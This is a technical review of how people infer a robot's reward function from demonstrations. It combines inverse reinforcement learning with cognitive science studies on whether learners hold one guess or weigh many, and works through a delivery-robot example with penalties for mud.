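# Choosing demonstrations of a robot's behavior for people who hold one guess at a time about its reward

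## How a robot's behavior can teach people its reward

A robot that plans its own actions usually picks the plan that scores highest under a reward function, a rule that sets gains and penalties for what happens. The people around the robot seldom know this rule, so they watch what the robot does and form expectations about what it will do next. Several research groups have tried to speed up this process. A teacher, which may be the robot's own software, picks a few environments and shows a person a demonstration in each, meaning an example of the robot behaving optimally there. The teacher relies on the person to work out the reward function from these demonstrations.

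People most need to predict a robot's behavior in situations they have never watched. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car that has to change lanes quickly before a right turn and brakes suddenly to merge behind another car. A passenger who knows that the car puts safety well ahead of speed expects the braking, but a newcomer may be frightened. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) considers an engineer who must certify a delivery robot for all the terrain it might meet, and a robot vacuum's owner who wonders how much of the floor to clear. Poor prediction can also waste time. Assembly robots often stop when someone enters their workspace, and *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) notes that workers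 who can anticipate the robot cause fewer stops.

Knowing a robot's reward function helps a person in unfamiliar places, while memorizing what the robot did in each place helps only in those places. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) calls the reward function the most succinct and transferable representation of a task, since anyone who has it can compute a new plan when the environment changes. The person does not have to be able to write the function down. Huang and colleagues consider a qualitative feel for the robot's trade-offs enough.

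Lee and colleagues doubt that people who are given a robot's reward as a list of numbers can reliably work out the right path from it, especially when the list is long or an entry is hard to define, as "aggressiveness" is for a car. They cite earlier work by Sukkerd and colleagues, which suggests that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany the numbers.

### Reward as a weighted sum of features

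Most of this research writes the reward of a path in the same form:

$$R(\text{path}) = w_1\,\phi_1(\text{path}) + w_2\,\phi_2(\text{path}) + \dots + w_k\,\phi_k(\text{path})$$

Each $\phi$ is a feature, a quantity counted or measured along the path, such as steps taken or patches of mud crossed. Each $w$ is a weight, the gain or penalty for one unit of that feature. The robot's best path in an environment is the one with the largest total reward. The simulated car of Huang and colleagues has five features, including its distance to the other car, its acceleration and how much it turns. This form restricts the designer less than it seems to, because a feature can be as complicated as the designer likes.

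Only the ratios between the weights affect behavior. Doubling every weight doubles every path's total and doesn't change which path is best, so one weight can serve as the unit for the rest. The teaching methods also assume that the person already knows the features and lacks only the weights. This is a simplification, and the experiments are set up to match it. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, for instance, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) told participants what the features were before showing them anything.

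### What one demonstration rules out

A delivery robot has to bring a package to its destination, and both steps and mud count against it. Mud lies on the straight route. The robot walks around it, at a price of two extra steps. What a person can learn from this depends on the path that the robot did not take. Had mud cost less than two steps, the straight route would have scored higher and the robot would have used it. So mud must cost at least two steps. In general, for every path that the robot could have taken instead,

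$$w \cdot \big[\phi(\text{path taken}) - \phi(\text{path not taken})\big] \ge 0,$$

where the dot stands for multiplying each weight by its feature difference and adding up the results. Any set of weights that breaks the inequality drops out.

How many possible rewards a demonstration rules out depends on where the robot starts. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) gives the example of a grid of six cells, some white and some grey. From one starting cell, the robot's path shows that neither color earns a positive reward and that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equally bad. From the top right cell, the best path avoids the grey cell, and that single demonstration narrows the possible reward weights as much as the robot's complete plan for every cell would. Demonstrations in some other environments are nearly useless for teaching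 the reward. Huang and colleagues point out that a car alone on a highway keeps to its lane at the speed limit whether it is timid or aggressive.

It is not certain which untaken paths a person has in mind. The standard calculation generates them by changing one action at a time along the robot's path and having the robot act optimally afterwards. Lee and colleagues object that this produces paths no one would think of, such as one that first avoids the mud and then goes through it. They expect a person to compare the demonstration with the path that person had predicted, which at least makes sense under some reward function.

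### Inferring a reward from behavior

Inferring a reward function from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and learns behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the central difficulty, that many reward functions fit any given behavior. A reward of zero for everything, for example, fits all behavior, because no path is then better than another.

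Ramachandran and Amir concluded that a single answer is the wrong thing to ask for and that a learner should have a probability for each candidate. Call each candidate reward function a guess. Bayes' rule gives its probability once the demonstrations are in:

$$P(\text{guess} \mid \text{demonstrations}) \;\propto\; P(\text{demonstrations} \mid \text{guess}) \times P(\text{guess})$$

The last term is the prior, the probability of the guess before seeing the robot's behavior. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of that behavior if the guess were true. Multiplying the two for every guess and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each guess after seeing the behavior.

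The likelihood can be strict or lenient. A strict learner sets it to 1 if the robot's path is optimal under the guess and 0 if it is not, so each demonstration either keeps a guess or eliminates it. Ramachandran and Amir use a lenient version, in which the likelihood of an action rises exponentially with its value under the guess. An action that is poor under a guess then makes that guess less probable without eliminating it.

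A sample is one guess drawn at random from the posterior, so that $P(\text{sample} = \text{guess}) = P(\text{guess} \mid \text{demonstrations})$. A guess with a posterior probability of one third comes up in a third of the draws. Ramachandran and Amir use samples to estimate the average of the posterior, which is hard to calculate directly. Their algorithm averages many samples and doesn't rely on a single one to represent the whole posterior.

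People seem to infer rewards from behavior from an early age. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), infants watched an agent reach two goals equally often, but with more effort for one than the other. They then expected the agent to prefer the goal it had worked harder to reach. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) describes a puppet that took crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, but cookies when the cookies were closer. Five-year-olds allowed for the distance and concluded that the puppet liked crackers better, which is the same reasoning that the mud detour calls for. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), people watched animated figures move through simple mazes, and models that run a planner backwards with Bayes'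 rule gave a good quantitative account of the goals people inferred.

Wise, Charpentier and colleagues (2023) report a computer game that is closer to the robot case in *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*. In the first experiment, 150 people predicted the moves of a virtual predator that was drawn to one of three features. The predator's preferences stayed the same while the layout changed from game to game. Predictions were well above chance and improved over the games, and 99.3% of participants rated the predator's preferences more accurately than someone who had learned nothing would have. The best-fitting model mixed reward inference with a simpler habit of learning which moves the predator tended to make, and reward inference had an average weight of 0.87 out of 1.

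There is less direct evidence for robots. Narayan taught people about two grid-world robots and asked 25 of the participants to explain their answers in writing. Fifteen wrote mostly about features, costs and trade-offs, and they predicted the robots' behavior better than most of the others did. Two mainly copied earlier demonstrations. The other eight used three other styles. With groups this small, the ranking of the styles could easily change in a larger study.

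None of these findings establishes how many candidate rewards a person keeps in mind at once, and the usual method for choosing demonstrations depends on that number.

### The usual way to choose demonstrations

The teacher cannot make the robot behave in a more instructive way, because the robot always takes its best path. What the teacher can choose is the environment. Huang and colleagues state the problem as a search for the environments $E_1, \dots, E_n$ that give the true weights $w^*$ the highest posterior probability:

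$$\max_{E_1,\dots,E_n} \; P\big(w^* \mid \text{the robot's best paths in } E_1,\dots,E_n\big)$$

Trying every combination would take too long, so their program adds one environment at a time, choosing the one that raises this probability most, and stops when no addition raises it further. Brown and Niekum instead look for the fewest demonstrations after which the learner's plan performs about as well as the robot's. Lee and colleagues look for the demonstration that most shrinks the range of weights a person could still believe in.

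All three assume a full-posterior learner, someone who holds a probability for every remaining guess and predicts by weighing the guesses together. Huang and colleagues relaxed the strict version of this assumption in a study of simulated driving by allowing for people who cannot tell an optimal path from one close to it. These learners judge each guess more crudely but still judge all of them.

The assumption makes the teacher's job much easier. A demonstration rules out the same guesses for a strict full-posterior learner whether it is shown first or last, and the learner never returns to a guess it has ruled out. Huang and colleagues rely on this when they argue that picking environments one at a time gives nearly the best possible set.

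### A delivery robot with four possible rewards

In a simplified version of the delivery robot example, the robot loses 1 point of reward for every step and an extra amount for crossing a patch of mud. The learner starts with four guesses about that extra penalty, 1, 3, 5 or 7 points, and considers them equally likely. The true penalty is 3 points, the same ratio of mud to steps that Lee and colleagues gave their robot in 2024. Their version also has a recharging station, and its second environment has two patches of mud, while this example has only one.

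In demonstration A, the robot takes a detour around the mud that adds 2 steps to its route. In demonstration B, the only detour adds 4 steps, and the robot crosses the mud instead. Suppose the straight route takes 4 steps in both environments and each step has a penalty of 1. Crossing then has a total penalty of 4 plus the penalty for the mud, while the detour has a total penalty of 6 in A and 8 in B.

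| Guess: price of mud | Cost of crossing | Best path in A | Best path in B | Posterior after A | Posterior after B | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | cross | cross | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 (true) | 7 | detour | cross | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | detour | detour | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 11 | detour | detour | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Demonstration A leaves the guesses 3, 5 and 7, and B leaves 1 and 3. Only 3 is consistent with both, so the two demonstrations are enough for a strict full-posterior learner to identify the true guess. A teacher who picks one environment at a time would start with B, because it raises the probability of the true guess to one half, while A raises it only to one third. The teacher would then add A, though starting with A gives the same final result. Other detours teach less than B. If the way around took 6 extra steps, the robot would cross and the learner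 could rule out only 7. At 8 extra steps, every guess predicts crossing, so the learner would learn nothing.

A can mislead when seen alone. After watching only A, a full-posterior learner has three remaining guesses, and under two of them the robot takes the detour in the environment of B. The learner therefore expects the detour with probability two thirds, and is wrong. Lee and colleagues choose their second demonstration for this reason. A person who has just seen the robot avoid mud may well expect it to go to great lengths to do so, and the second path puts an upper limit on how far it will go.

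Showing A again changes nothing for the strict learner, who has already dropped the guess of 1 and whose other three guesses still fit. Under a lenient likelihood, the repeat would count as new evidence and make the guess of 1 even less probable. The order of the demonstrations would still not matter, because Bayes' rule multiplies their likelihoods, and the product is the same in any order.

After seeing A, a full-posterior learner holds three guesses, each with probability one third. Some experiments in cognitive science suggest that people often hold a single guess instead. After A, such a person thinks the penalty for mud is 3, or 5, or 7, and predicts the robot's next path from that number alone. If the number is 3, B gives no reason to change it. If it is 5 or 7, B contradicts it, and the learner has to find another guess, perhaps without remembering that A ruled out 1. The teacher's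 problem is to choose which demonstrations to show, in what order and how often, to a learner who holds only one of the four guesses.

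## Judging whether learners hold one guess or many

Suppose thirty people see only demonstration A, in which the delivery robot detours around the mud, and then predict its path in the environment of B. Three guesses about its reward remain, and under two of them the robot would detour again. If the thirty are single-guess learners, each holding one guess at a time, picked at random from the three, and predicting from it alone, about twenty will predict the detour. If they are full-posterior learners who weigh all three guesses and predict the detour two thirds of the time, the expected number is also twenty. The group's total therefore cannot distinguish these two kinds of learner, so an experimenter needs several answers from each person.

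### Sorting objects by a rule

Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, modeled people's answers in a well-known category-learning task, using results that Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley published in 1994. People learned to sort nine objects into categories A and B, then sorted seven new ones. Each object had four features, each coded 0 or 1. Goodman and colleagues' model includes all the logical rules that can be formed from these features, gives shorter rules a higher prior, and allows for a few misclassified examples. The average of all the rules' classifications, weighted by the posterior, correlated almost perfectly with the share of people who put each object in category A ($R^2 = 0.98$).

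Group averages can make people who each hold one rule look like full-posterior learners, so telling the two apart requires following individuals from object to object. Two of the most probable rules in the model use one feature each: an object belongs to A if its first feature is 0, or if its third feature is 0. The new object 0110 belongs to A under the first-feature rule and to B under the third-feature rule, while 1100 is the reverse. In the experiment, 56% of people put 0110 in A and 53% put 1100 there. Such near-even splits can arise without any individual being indifferent, because someone who follows either rule will put one of these objects in A and the other in B.

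Seven answers of A or B can form 128 patterns, and the 1994 data gave the frequencies of 36 of them. Goodman and colleagues compared two models of these frequencies. The first reproduces the group average for every object exactly but treats one person's seven answers as unrelated, and it explained only 24% of the variation. The second, which explained 85%, assumes that each person draws a single rule from the posterior and applies it to all seven objects, with a 9% chance of a slip on each answer.

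There is good evidence that people used one rule, or at most a few, but weaker evidence about where the rule came from. RULEX, an older model in which people build a rule by simple heuristics and add exceptions to it, explained 86% of the same variation, though with more adjustable parameters. Goodman and colleagues take no position on how a person arrives at a rule.

They also ran a larger test of their own, in which 47 undergraduates saw drawings of amoeba-like creatures that varied in seven ways, such as body shape and the presence of fins. Participants studied three to six members of a species and two non-members for 15 to 30 seconds, then judged whether each of the 128 possible creatures belonged to the species, without feedback. In one run, a rule about a single feature agreed with 97% of the participant's answers, while other one-feature rules agreed with about half. That rule misclassified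 one of the five creatures on the study screen, even though a different feature would have sorted all five correctly. People can evidently settle on a guess that conflicts with an example they have just seen. Another participant was harder to classify, because none of the five most probable rules matched more than 88% of the answers and several came close to that. This person may have mixed rules or applied one carelessly.

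### Predicting everyday quantities, once and again

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked people to estimate everyday quantities from partial information, such as how long a man who is now 18 will live, or how long a poem is if a friend has quoted its fifth line. Between 126 and 197 people answered in each of eight domains, and the median answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives for someone who knows the real distribution of each quantity.

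Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked how little each person would need to know to produce those medians. In their simulation, a person predicting a cake's total baking time recalls two cakes, ignores any that baked for less time than this one already has, and reports the shortest baking time among the rest. If neither cake qualifies, the person adds 30% to the time so far. Groups of simulated people reasoning this way matched the human medians better than the full Bayesian model did in six of the eight domains. They failed badly on life spans, because hardly any of them recalled a person who lived past 96, so the simulation predicted that a 96-year-old would reach 124.8. Cutting the 30% to 3% in that domain repaired the fit, but Mozer and colleagues made this change after seeing the failure.

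They also had no measure of how much individuals differed, so they instead used how much the median would vary if the whole experiment were repeated. By this measure, the human data varied at least as much as the two-cake simulation. That result is equally consistent with people knowing very little and with people knowing a great deal but answering carelessly.

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, drew a different conclusion from the same experiment. They pointed out that the whole spread of answers, not only the median, was close to the posterior, as it would be if each person knew roughly how baking times are distributed and answered with one sample from that knowledge. But a crowd would give the same spread if each person knew about only two cakes, which the account of Mozer and colleagues allows.

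Asking a person the same question twice reveals a little more about whether they hold one guess or many. Averaging many people's estimates usually brings them closer to the truth, and Vul and Pashler (2008) found, as Steegen et al. (2014) recount, that averaging one person's estimates can help too. If people put everything they knew into their first answer, a second would add nothing, so the benefit suggests that each answer uses only part of what the person knows. The two answers were also less similar when more time had passed between them.

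Vul and colleagues tried something similar with prices, asking people for several estimates of what an item such as a diamond ring costs. One person's estimates varied much less than real prices do, while the differences between people followed the real variation more closely. Either people were reusing the few prices that had first come to mind, or each had a narrow and mistaken idea of the market. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that these data fit both explanations, but they lean towards reuse. One of their reasons is the effect of delay that Vul and Pashler had found. Another is that participants with lower working memory capacity gave less similar repeated guesses (Hourihan and Benjamin, 2010), which makes sense if the similarity comes from remembering the earlier guess.

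Children show the effect of delay as well. *Rational Randomness*, by Bonawitz, Gopnik and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a bag of 20 red and 5 blue chips tipped over and a chip fell unseen into a machine. Children guessed the chip's color three times, either in one sitting or a week apart. When the guesses were a week apart, each child's guesses depended less on one another, and the group's guesses came closer to the bag's mix of 80% red and 20% blue.

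### Guessing what a new word means

Someone who hears an unknown word while looking at several objects has much the same problem as someone watching a robot, since one scene leaves several meanings open and only later scenes can narrow them down. Yu and Smith (2007) showed people a few pictures at a time with the same number of made-up words. By the end, people had learned many of the pairings. Yu and Smith measured only this final result, but concluded that people must have been considering several meanings for each word.

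In *Propose but verify*, Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013) recorded every guess learners made. Fifteen undergraduates heard twelve made-up words five times each, each time with five pictures on the screen. One picture always showed the correct object, and no wrong object appeared with the same word more than twice. Participants clicked on the object they thought the word meant and received no feedback. Accuracy rose slowly over the five rounds, as it would if people were gathering evidence about all the candidates.

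People who had just guessed wrong chose the right object about one time in five the next time the word came up, which is chance, and their eyes did not linger on it either. They should have done better if they had kept other candidates in mind, because the right object had been on the screen both times. Someone who clicked on a door when the word meant "bear", for example, had also been shown a bear, and saw another the next time. After a correct guess, people did better than chance but far from perfectly, so they sometimes forgot even their own guess. Trueswell and colleagues concluded that people propose one meaning, check it against the next scene and start again if it fails.

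An earlier study with more natural material had similar results. Medina and colleagues (2011) played muted videos of parents talking to small children and had people guess which word the parent was using at a marked moment. After a wrong guess, people got the next video right 11% of the time, compared with 9% for others who saw that video on its own.

The main challenge to the one-guess view comes from a much larger experiment by Yurovsky and Frank (2014), in *An Integrative Account of Constraints on Cross-Situational Learning*. They tested 1,196 people online in sixteen conditions, varying the number of objects on the screen from two to eight and the interval between the two appearances of each word. For half the words, the second screen contained the object the participant had chosen the first time, surrounded by new ones. For the other half, it contained an object the participant had seen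 but not chosen. Someone who remembers only their chosen guess would have to pick at random in the second case, but participants did better than chance in all sixteen conditions.

People could have been choosing whatever looked familiar, so in a second experiment Yurovsky and Frank showed an object people had not chosen with a new word. People responded differently than they did with the original word, which suggests that they had linked the object to that word. But they remembered the object they had chosen much better than the others, and the gap widened as the number of objects grew. A model that could divide a learner's attention in any proportion fit best when it gave about 0.6 of the attention to the favored object and spread the rest over the others.

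Fifteen people is a small sample for detecting a faint memory of rejected candidates, which may explain part of the disagreement. Trueswell and colleagues also placed many other words between two appearances of the same one, but they reached the same conclusion in two follow-up experiments that reduced some screens to two objects. Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues (2023) reviewed the whole literature in *What have we learned from 15 years of research* and judged that a mixed account fits it best. Among other evidence, they cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people clicked on the right object but still glanced at a wrong one that had often accompanied the word. They expect the balance between holding one guess and holding many to shift with the number of candidates, the instructions, time pressure and the learner's age.

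A learner who holds only one guess about a robot's reward is therefore a simplification. A person who thinks the penalty for mud is 7 may still have some idea that it could be 3. That memory could be weaker than in the word experiments, where the screen showed every candidate, because someone watching a robot has to think of the alternatives unaided.

### When one sample is enough

Mozer and colleagues considered their result a problem for Bayesian accounts of the mind. They wrote that the sampling account would have differed little from the Bayesian one if it had taken twenty samples per person to match the data, but that with two samples the accounts were qualitatively distinct. They also warned that one can describe nearly any rule of thumb as Bayesian with suitable assumptions.

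Vul and colleagues reply that a few samples give a poor estimate of a probability but often a perfectly good decision. Take a choice between two options, and let $p$ be the posterior probability that the likelier option is correct, so that $p$ lies between 0.5 and 1. A full-posterior learner who always picks the likelier option is right with probability $p$. Another learner draws $k$ samples, where $k$ is odd, and picks the option that most of them favor. The probability that this is the likelier option is

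$$q = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{k-j},$$

and the learner's chance of being right is

$$q\,p + (1-q)(1-p).$$

The last term covers cases where the samples favor the less likely option and that option is correct. For $p = 0.7$, a single sample gives $q = 0.7$ and an accuracy of $0.49 + 0.09$, or 58%. Three samples raise $q$ to 0.784 and accuracy to 61.4%, while the full posterior gives 70%. The gap between one sample and the full posterior is close to its largest here. It is smaller when $p$ is near 0.5, because even the full posterior is then little better than guessing, and when $p$ is near 1, because almost any sample then points to the right answer. If all values of $p$ between 0.5 and 1 are equally likely, the average accuracy is 67% with one sample, 70% with three and 75% with the full posterior. Guessing gives 50%, so the first sample provides two thirds of the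 possible improvement.

Whether it is worth drawing more than one sample depends on how long sampling takes. Suppose entering a prediction takes three seconds and drawing a sample takes half a second, and that a correct answer earns a point while a wrong one loses a point. With one sample, the learner gains a third of a point on average every 3.5 seconds, or about 9.5 points in 100 seconds. With three samples, the average gain per answer rises to 0.4 points, but each answer takes 4.5 seconds, so the total falls to 8.9. Under this scoring, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. If wrong answers lose no points and a sample takes as long as the action, the learner does best by drawing no samples and guessing as fast as possible. For choices among as many as 32 options, one sample is still best over a wide range of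 relative sampling times.

This analysis makes assumptions that may not fit a person learning about a robot. It assumes that the learner wants the most reward per unit of time over many decisions, and that the only drawback of drawing a sample is the time it takes. Vul and colleagues suggest that a ratio near ten is realistic for laboratory tasks, but they call this speculation. Their learner also draws new samples for every decision, whereas someone who has formed a guess about a robot's reward can use it for every later prediction. Vul and colleagues expect people to draw more samples when they can reuse them in this way.

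Higher stakes should have the same effect. Vul and colleagues estimated how many samples would account for people's choices in 25 earlier studies of repeated decisions between uncertain options. The number rose with the money at stake (correlation 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). An engineer who has to certify a robot may therefore consider more possibilities than a volunteer who earns cents per answer. Small samples are also risky where an unlikely outcome would be disastrous. In Vul and colleagues' example, a Russian roulette player who imagines only one or two outcomes will probably not imagine the chamber with the bullet.

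The calculation also assumes that every sample is drawn independently from the exact posterior, which can take a lot of computation. Many algorithms avoid this by making a small change to the current guess and then deciding whether to keep the change. Over a long run, each guess comes up about as often as its posterior probability warrants, but successive guesses tend to be similar, which statisticians call autocorrelation. Ten successive guesses may therefore carry no more information than two or three independent ones. Vul and colleagues cite Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), who argued that when each step takes time or effort, a learner does best to stop after very few steps, even though the resulting guess is biased.

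Repeated answers are harder to interpret because they are autocorrelated. If someone answers two questions within a minute as though the penalty for mud is 7, they may have kept that guess or may have moved from 7 to 6.8. A longer gap between the questions makes these cases easier to tell apart, but it also gives the person time to forget.

The reply is a reasonable defense of calling people Bayesian, since people make probable guesses more often and the resulting decisions are often good. But a teacher has more reason to side with Mozer and colleagues. Given the same evidence, a learner who holds a single sample can be entirely wrong about the mud while a learner who holds the full posterior is only unsure, and the two need different examples next.

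### Other reasons why answers vary

It is tempting to conclude that people sample whenever a group's answers match a posterior. Several other processes can produce the match.

Perhaps everyone works out the best answer and some people slip. Bonawitz and colleagues tested this by setting the share of red chips at 50%, 75% or 95%, and children guessed red more often as the share rose. A fixed rate of slips would have given about the same result at 75% and 95%, because red is the best answer in both. But if children slip less often when the choice is easier, the same rise would appear without any sampling.

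Children might also say "red" more often because they have seen more red. In another version of the experiment, one bag held 14 red and 6 blue chips, a second bag held 2 blue chips, and the experimenter picked a bag at random. Red made up 64% of the chips, but the chance of a red chip falling out was only 35%. Children guessed red 32% of the time, so they had taken the choice of bag into account. This is good evidence that they reasoned about probabilities, but weak evidence of how many possibilities each child had in mind, because children who considered both colors and answered in proportion would give the same result.

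Differences in prior belief are harder to exclude. Two people may both be full-posterior learners, yet one may start out convinced that mud carries a large penalty for robots and the other that the penalty is tiny. They would then give different answers after demonstration A, both confidently. Schulz, Bonawitz and Griffiths (2007) took account of what children already believed before they saw evidence about the cause of an event. When the posterior then gave one cause a probability of 80%, about 80% of the children chose it. This group result could arise either because each child was 80% sure or because four in five were certain. The effect of delay is more informative here, because people with stable convictions should give much the same answer all three times, whether they are asked minutes or weeks apart.

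Limited attention can produce almost the same answers as holding a single guess. A person who noticed only one feature during training will sort every new object by it, just like someone who considered many rules and kept one. The category-learning experiments rotated which visible trait represented which logical feature, so a general preference for some trait cannot explain why people's answers followed the more predictive features. But each person may still have attended to one feature after another until one worked. Such a search is close to Win-Stay, Lose-Sample, in which a learner keeps a guess until the evidence contradicts it and then samples another.

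For choosing demonstrations, whether a person's answers are consistent with one another matters more than which of these processes produced them. A slip on one question doesn't affect the next, but a wrong guess about the mud will distort every prediction that involves mud, whether the guess came from sampling, prior belief or inattention.

### What to look for in a learner's answers

None of these experiments used a robot's reward function, so a teacher who wants to know whether learners hold one guess or many has to test them. In a simple test with the delivery robot, the teacher shows demonstration A and then asks learners to predict what the robot will do when the detour adds four steps and when it adds six. If the penalty is 3, the robot will cross both times. If it is 5, the robot will take the detour only when it adds four steps, and if it is 7, the robot will take the detour both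 times. The table shows the share of people expected to give each pair of answers if nobody makes a mistake.

| How the person answers | Detour both times | Detour only at 4 extra steps | Cross both times | Detour only at 6 extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps one guess for both questions | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Weighs all guesses and picks the likelier path | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighs all guesses and answers in proportion, or draws a new guess for each question | 2/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

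The last column is the most informative because no single penalty for mud could make the robot accept a six-step detour and refuse a four-step one. If people in a group often give this pair of answers, either not all of them keep one guess or they often answer by mistake.

Two questions about mud cannot show whether an individual holds one guess or many. Someone who weighs all three guesses and picks the more likely path gives the same answers as someone convinced that the penalty is 5. More questions about mud would not help, because the path that most of the three guesses predict is always the one that the middle guess predicts.

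Questions about several features avoid this problem. For example, the robot may meet mud, sand or gravel, and the learner knows that two of them carry a penalty of 5 and the third carries none, but not which is which. The teacher asks about one patch of each, always with a detour of four extra steps. A learner who holds any single guess predicts that the robot will make two detours and cross the harmless ground. A learner who weighs all the guesses gives each detour a probability of two thirds and so predicts three detours. With the 9% rate of slips that Goodman and colleagues estimated, a learner who weighs the guesses predicts three detours about 75% of the time, and a single-guess learner about 7%. A person who draws a new guess for each question also predicts three detours fairly often, in 8 cases out of 27 without slips. A second round with different layouts helps to identify such people,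 because the terrain they expect the robot to cross will change, while a person with one settled guess will keep choosing the same terrain.

When asked how sure they are, a full-posterior learner should report a probability of two thirds, and a single-guess learner should be nearly certain. But the question may change the thinking it is meant to measure, so it is safer to collect the predictions first and the ratings afterwards. Vul and colleagues note that people seem to draw on many more possibilities when they rate how likely something is than when they choose.

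The word-learning experiments suggest one more check, which tests what a person remembers after a guess is contradicted. Once demonstration B has contradicted a person's guess of 7, the teacher offers 1 and 3 as replacements. Both fit B, but only 3 also fits A. Someone who had kept only the guess of 7 will choose between them at random, and someone who remembers more will tend to choose 3. That person may remember the other guesses or demonstration A, and the teacher can find out which by asking them to describe what the robot did in A.

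## Describing how a learner's guess changes

A learner who thinks the penalty for mud is 7 watches the robot walk straight through the mud in demonstration B and needs a new guess. Their new guess depends on how much they remember of demonstration A and how far from 7 they are willing to move. Psychologists have proposed several rules for how people revise a guess, and four are precise enough to simulate. A teacher needs that precision because choosing a good next demonstration requires predicting how the learner will react to it.

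### Keeping a guess until it fails

Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014), in *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, describe a learner who holds one guess and looks for another only when the evidence goes against it. For a strict learner, the rule has three steps:

1. Before the first demonstration, draw one guess from the prior.
2. After each demonstration, check whether the robot's path is the best one under the current guess. If it is, keep the guess.
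3. If it is not, draw a new guess from the posterior, given all the demonstrations so far, including the latest.

Suppose a large group follows this rule in the mud example. At the start, a quarter of the group holds each of the guesses 1, 3, 5 and 7. Demonstration A contradicts only the guess of 1. The quarter who held it redraw and split evenly among 3, 5 and 7, so each of these guesses is now held by a third of the group. Demonstration B contradicts 5 and 7, so the two thirds who hold them redraw. Everyone ends up holding 3, because it is the only guess that fits both demonstrations.

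At each stage, the share of people holding a guess equals the probability that a full-posterior learner would give it. This is true in general. Suppose the shares match the posterior before a demonstration, and the guesses that fit the demonstration have a combined probability of $s$. A guess that fits and had probability $p$ then has a share of

$$p + (1-s)\,\frac{p}{s} = \frac{p}{s}.$$

The first term counts the people who already held the guess and kept it. The second counts those who lost their old guess and drew this one. The result, $p/s$, is also what Bayes' rule gives. Since the shares match the prior at the start, they match the posterior after every demonstration.

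For a lenient learner, no single demonstration can rule out a guess. In the probabilistic version of the rule, the learner keeps the current guess with a probability equal to the likelihood of the demonstration under that guess, and otherwise redraws from the posterior. If a learner thinks the robot follows its best path nine times out of ten, then after demonstration A they keep a guess of 3 with probability 0.9 and a guess of 1 with probability 0.1. Across the group, 30% of people redraw, including a tenth of those whose guess had predicted the detour. Some who redraw get the same guess again.

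The shares still match the posterior, as Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2011) prove in *A Simple Sequential Algorithm for Approximating Bayesian Inference*. The proof covers any rule in which the probability of keeping a guess is its likelihood multiplied by a constant $a$ that is the same for all guesses:

$$P(\text{keep } h) = a \, P(\text{demonstration} \mid h).$$

The share of the group that keeps guess $h$ is then proportional to the guess's old probability times its likelihood, and therefore to its new posterior probability. So the guesses of the people who stay are distributed according to the posterior. The people who redraw do so from the posterior, so the guesses of the whole group follow it too.

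Setting $a = 1$ gives the simple version above. The fewest people redraw when $a$ is as large as it can be without any probability exceeding 1. Everyone whose guess predicted the detour would then keep that guess, and the share of people who redraw after A would fall from 30% to 22%. But a learner using this version has to know the highest likelihood among all the guesses, while the simple version requires only the likelihood of the current guess.

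The result holds only if people's first guesses follow the prior and their redraws take account of everything they have seen. The second condition is demanding. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that the learner still has to sample from the posterior, and that the rule saves effort only by requiring this less often. In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2016) object that the learner must store all past evidence for redraws, and that the rule does not specify how to redraw. A person could check four possible penalties for mud against both demonstrations, but with five features and many possible values for each weight, finding even one guess that fits everything could be hard.

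### Three experiments with blocks

Bonawitz and colleagues tested the rule by asking people for a guess before and after showing them new evidence. They compared the rule with independent resampling, in which a person draws a new guess from the posterior each time they are asked. Both rules give the same group totals, but under independent resampling a person often drops a guess that has just succeeded.

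In the first experiment, 36 four- and five-year-olds and 60 undergraduates saw red and yellow blocks that might light up when they touched. Participants predicted what would happen with two red blocks, two yellow blocks and one of each. The experimenter then touched a red block to a yellow one, which ruled out 12 of the 16 possible patterns, and asked again about the same-colored pairs. The group's answers correlated with the posterior at 0.92 for children and 0.97 for adults. Of the 15 children and 20 adults whose first guess fit what they saw, only two children and three adults changed their minds. Under independent resampling, 42% of the children and 62% of the adults would have changed theirs.

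This is good evidence against independent resampling but weak evidence that people held only one guess, because the experimenter had demonstrated a mixed pair, which gave no information about same-colored pairs. A person who weighed every pattern and already favored one answer about two red blocks would also have had no reason to change it.

The second experiment used less reliable evidence. A machine with a toy helicopter turned on in five out of six tries with red blocks, three out of six with green and one out of six with blue. The experimenter then brought out a white block that had lost its colored sleeve. Forty preschoolers and 60 undergraduates guessed the missing color, then guessed again after each of four tries with the block. For some participants the machine turned on once and then failed three times, and for the rest it failed once and then turned on three times.

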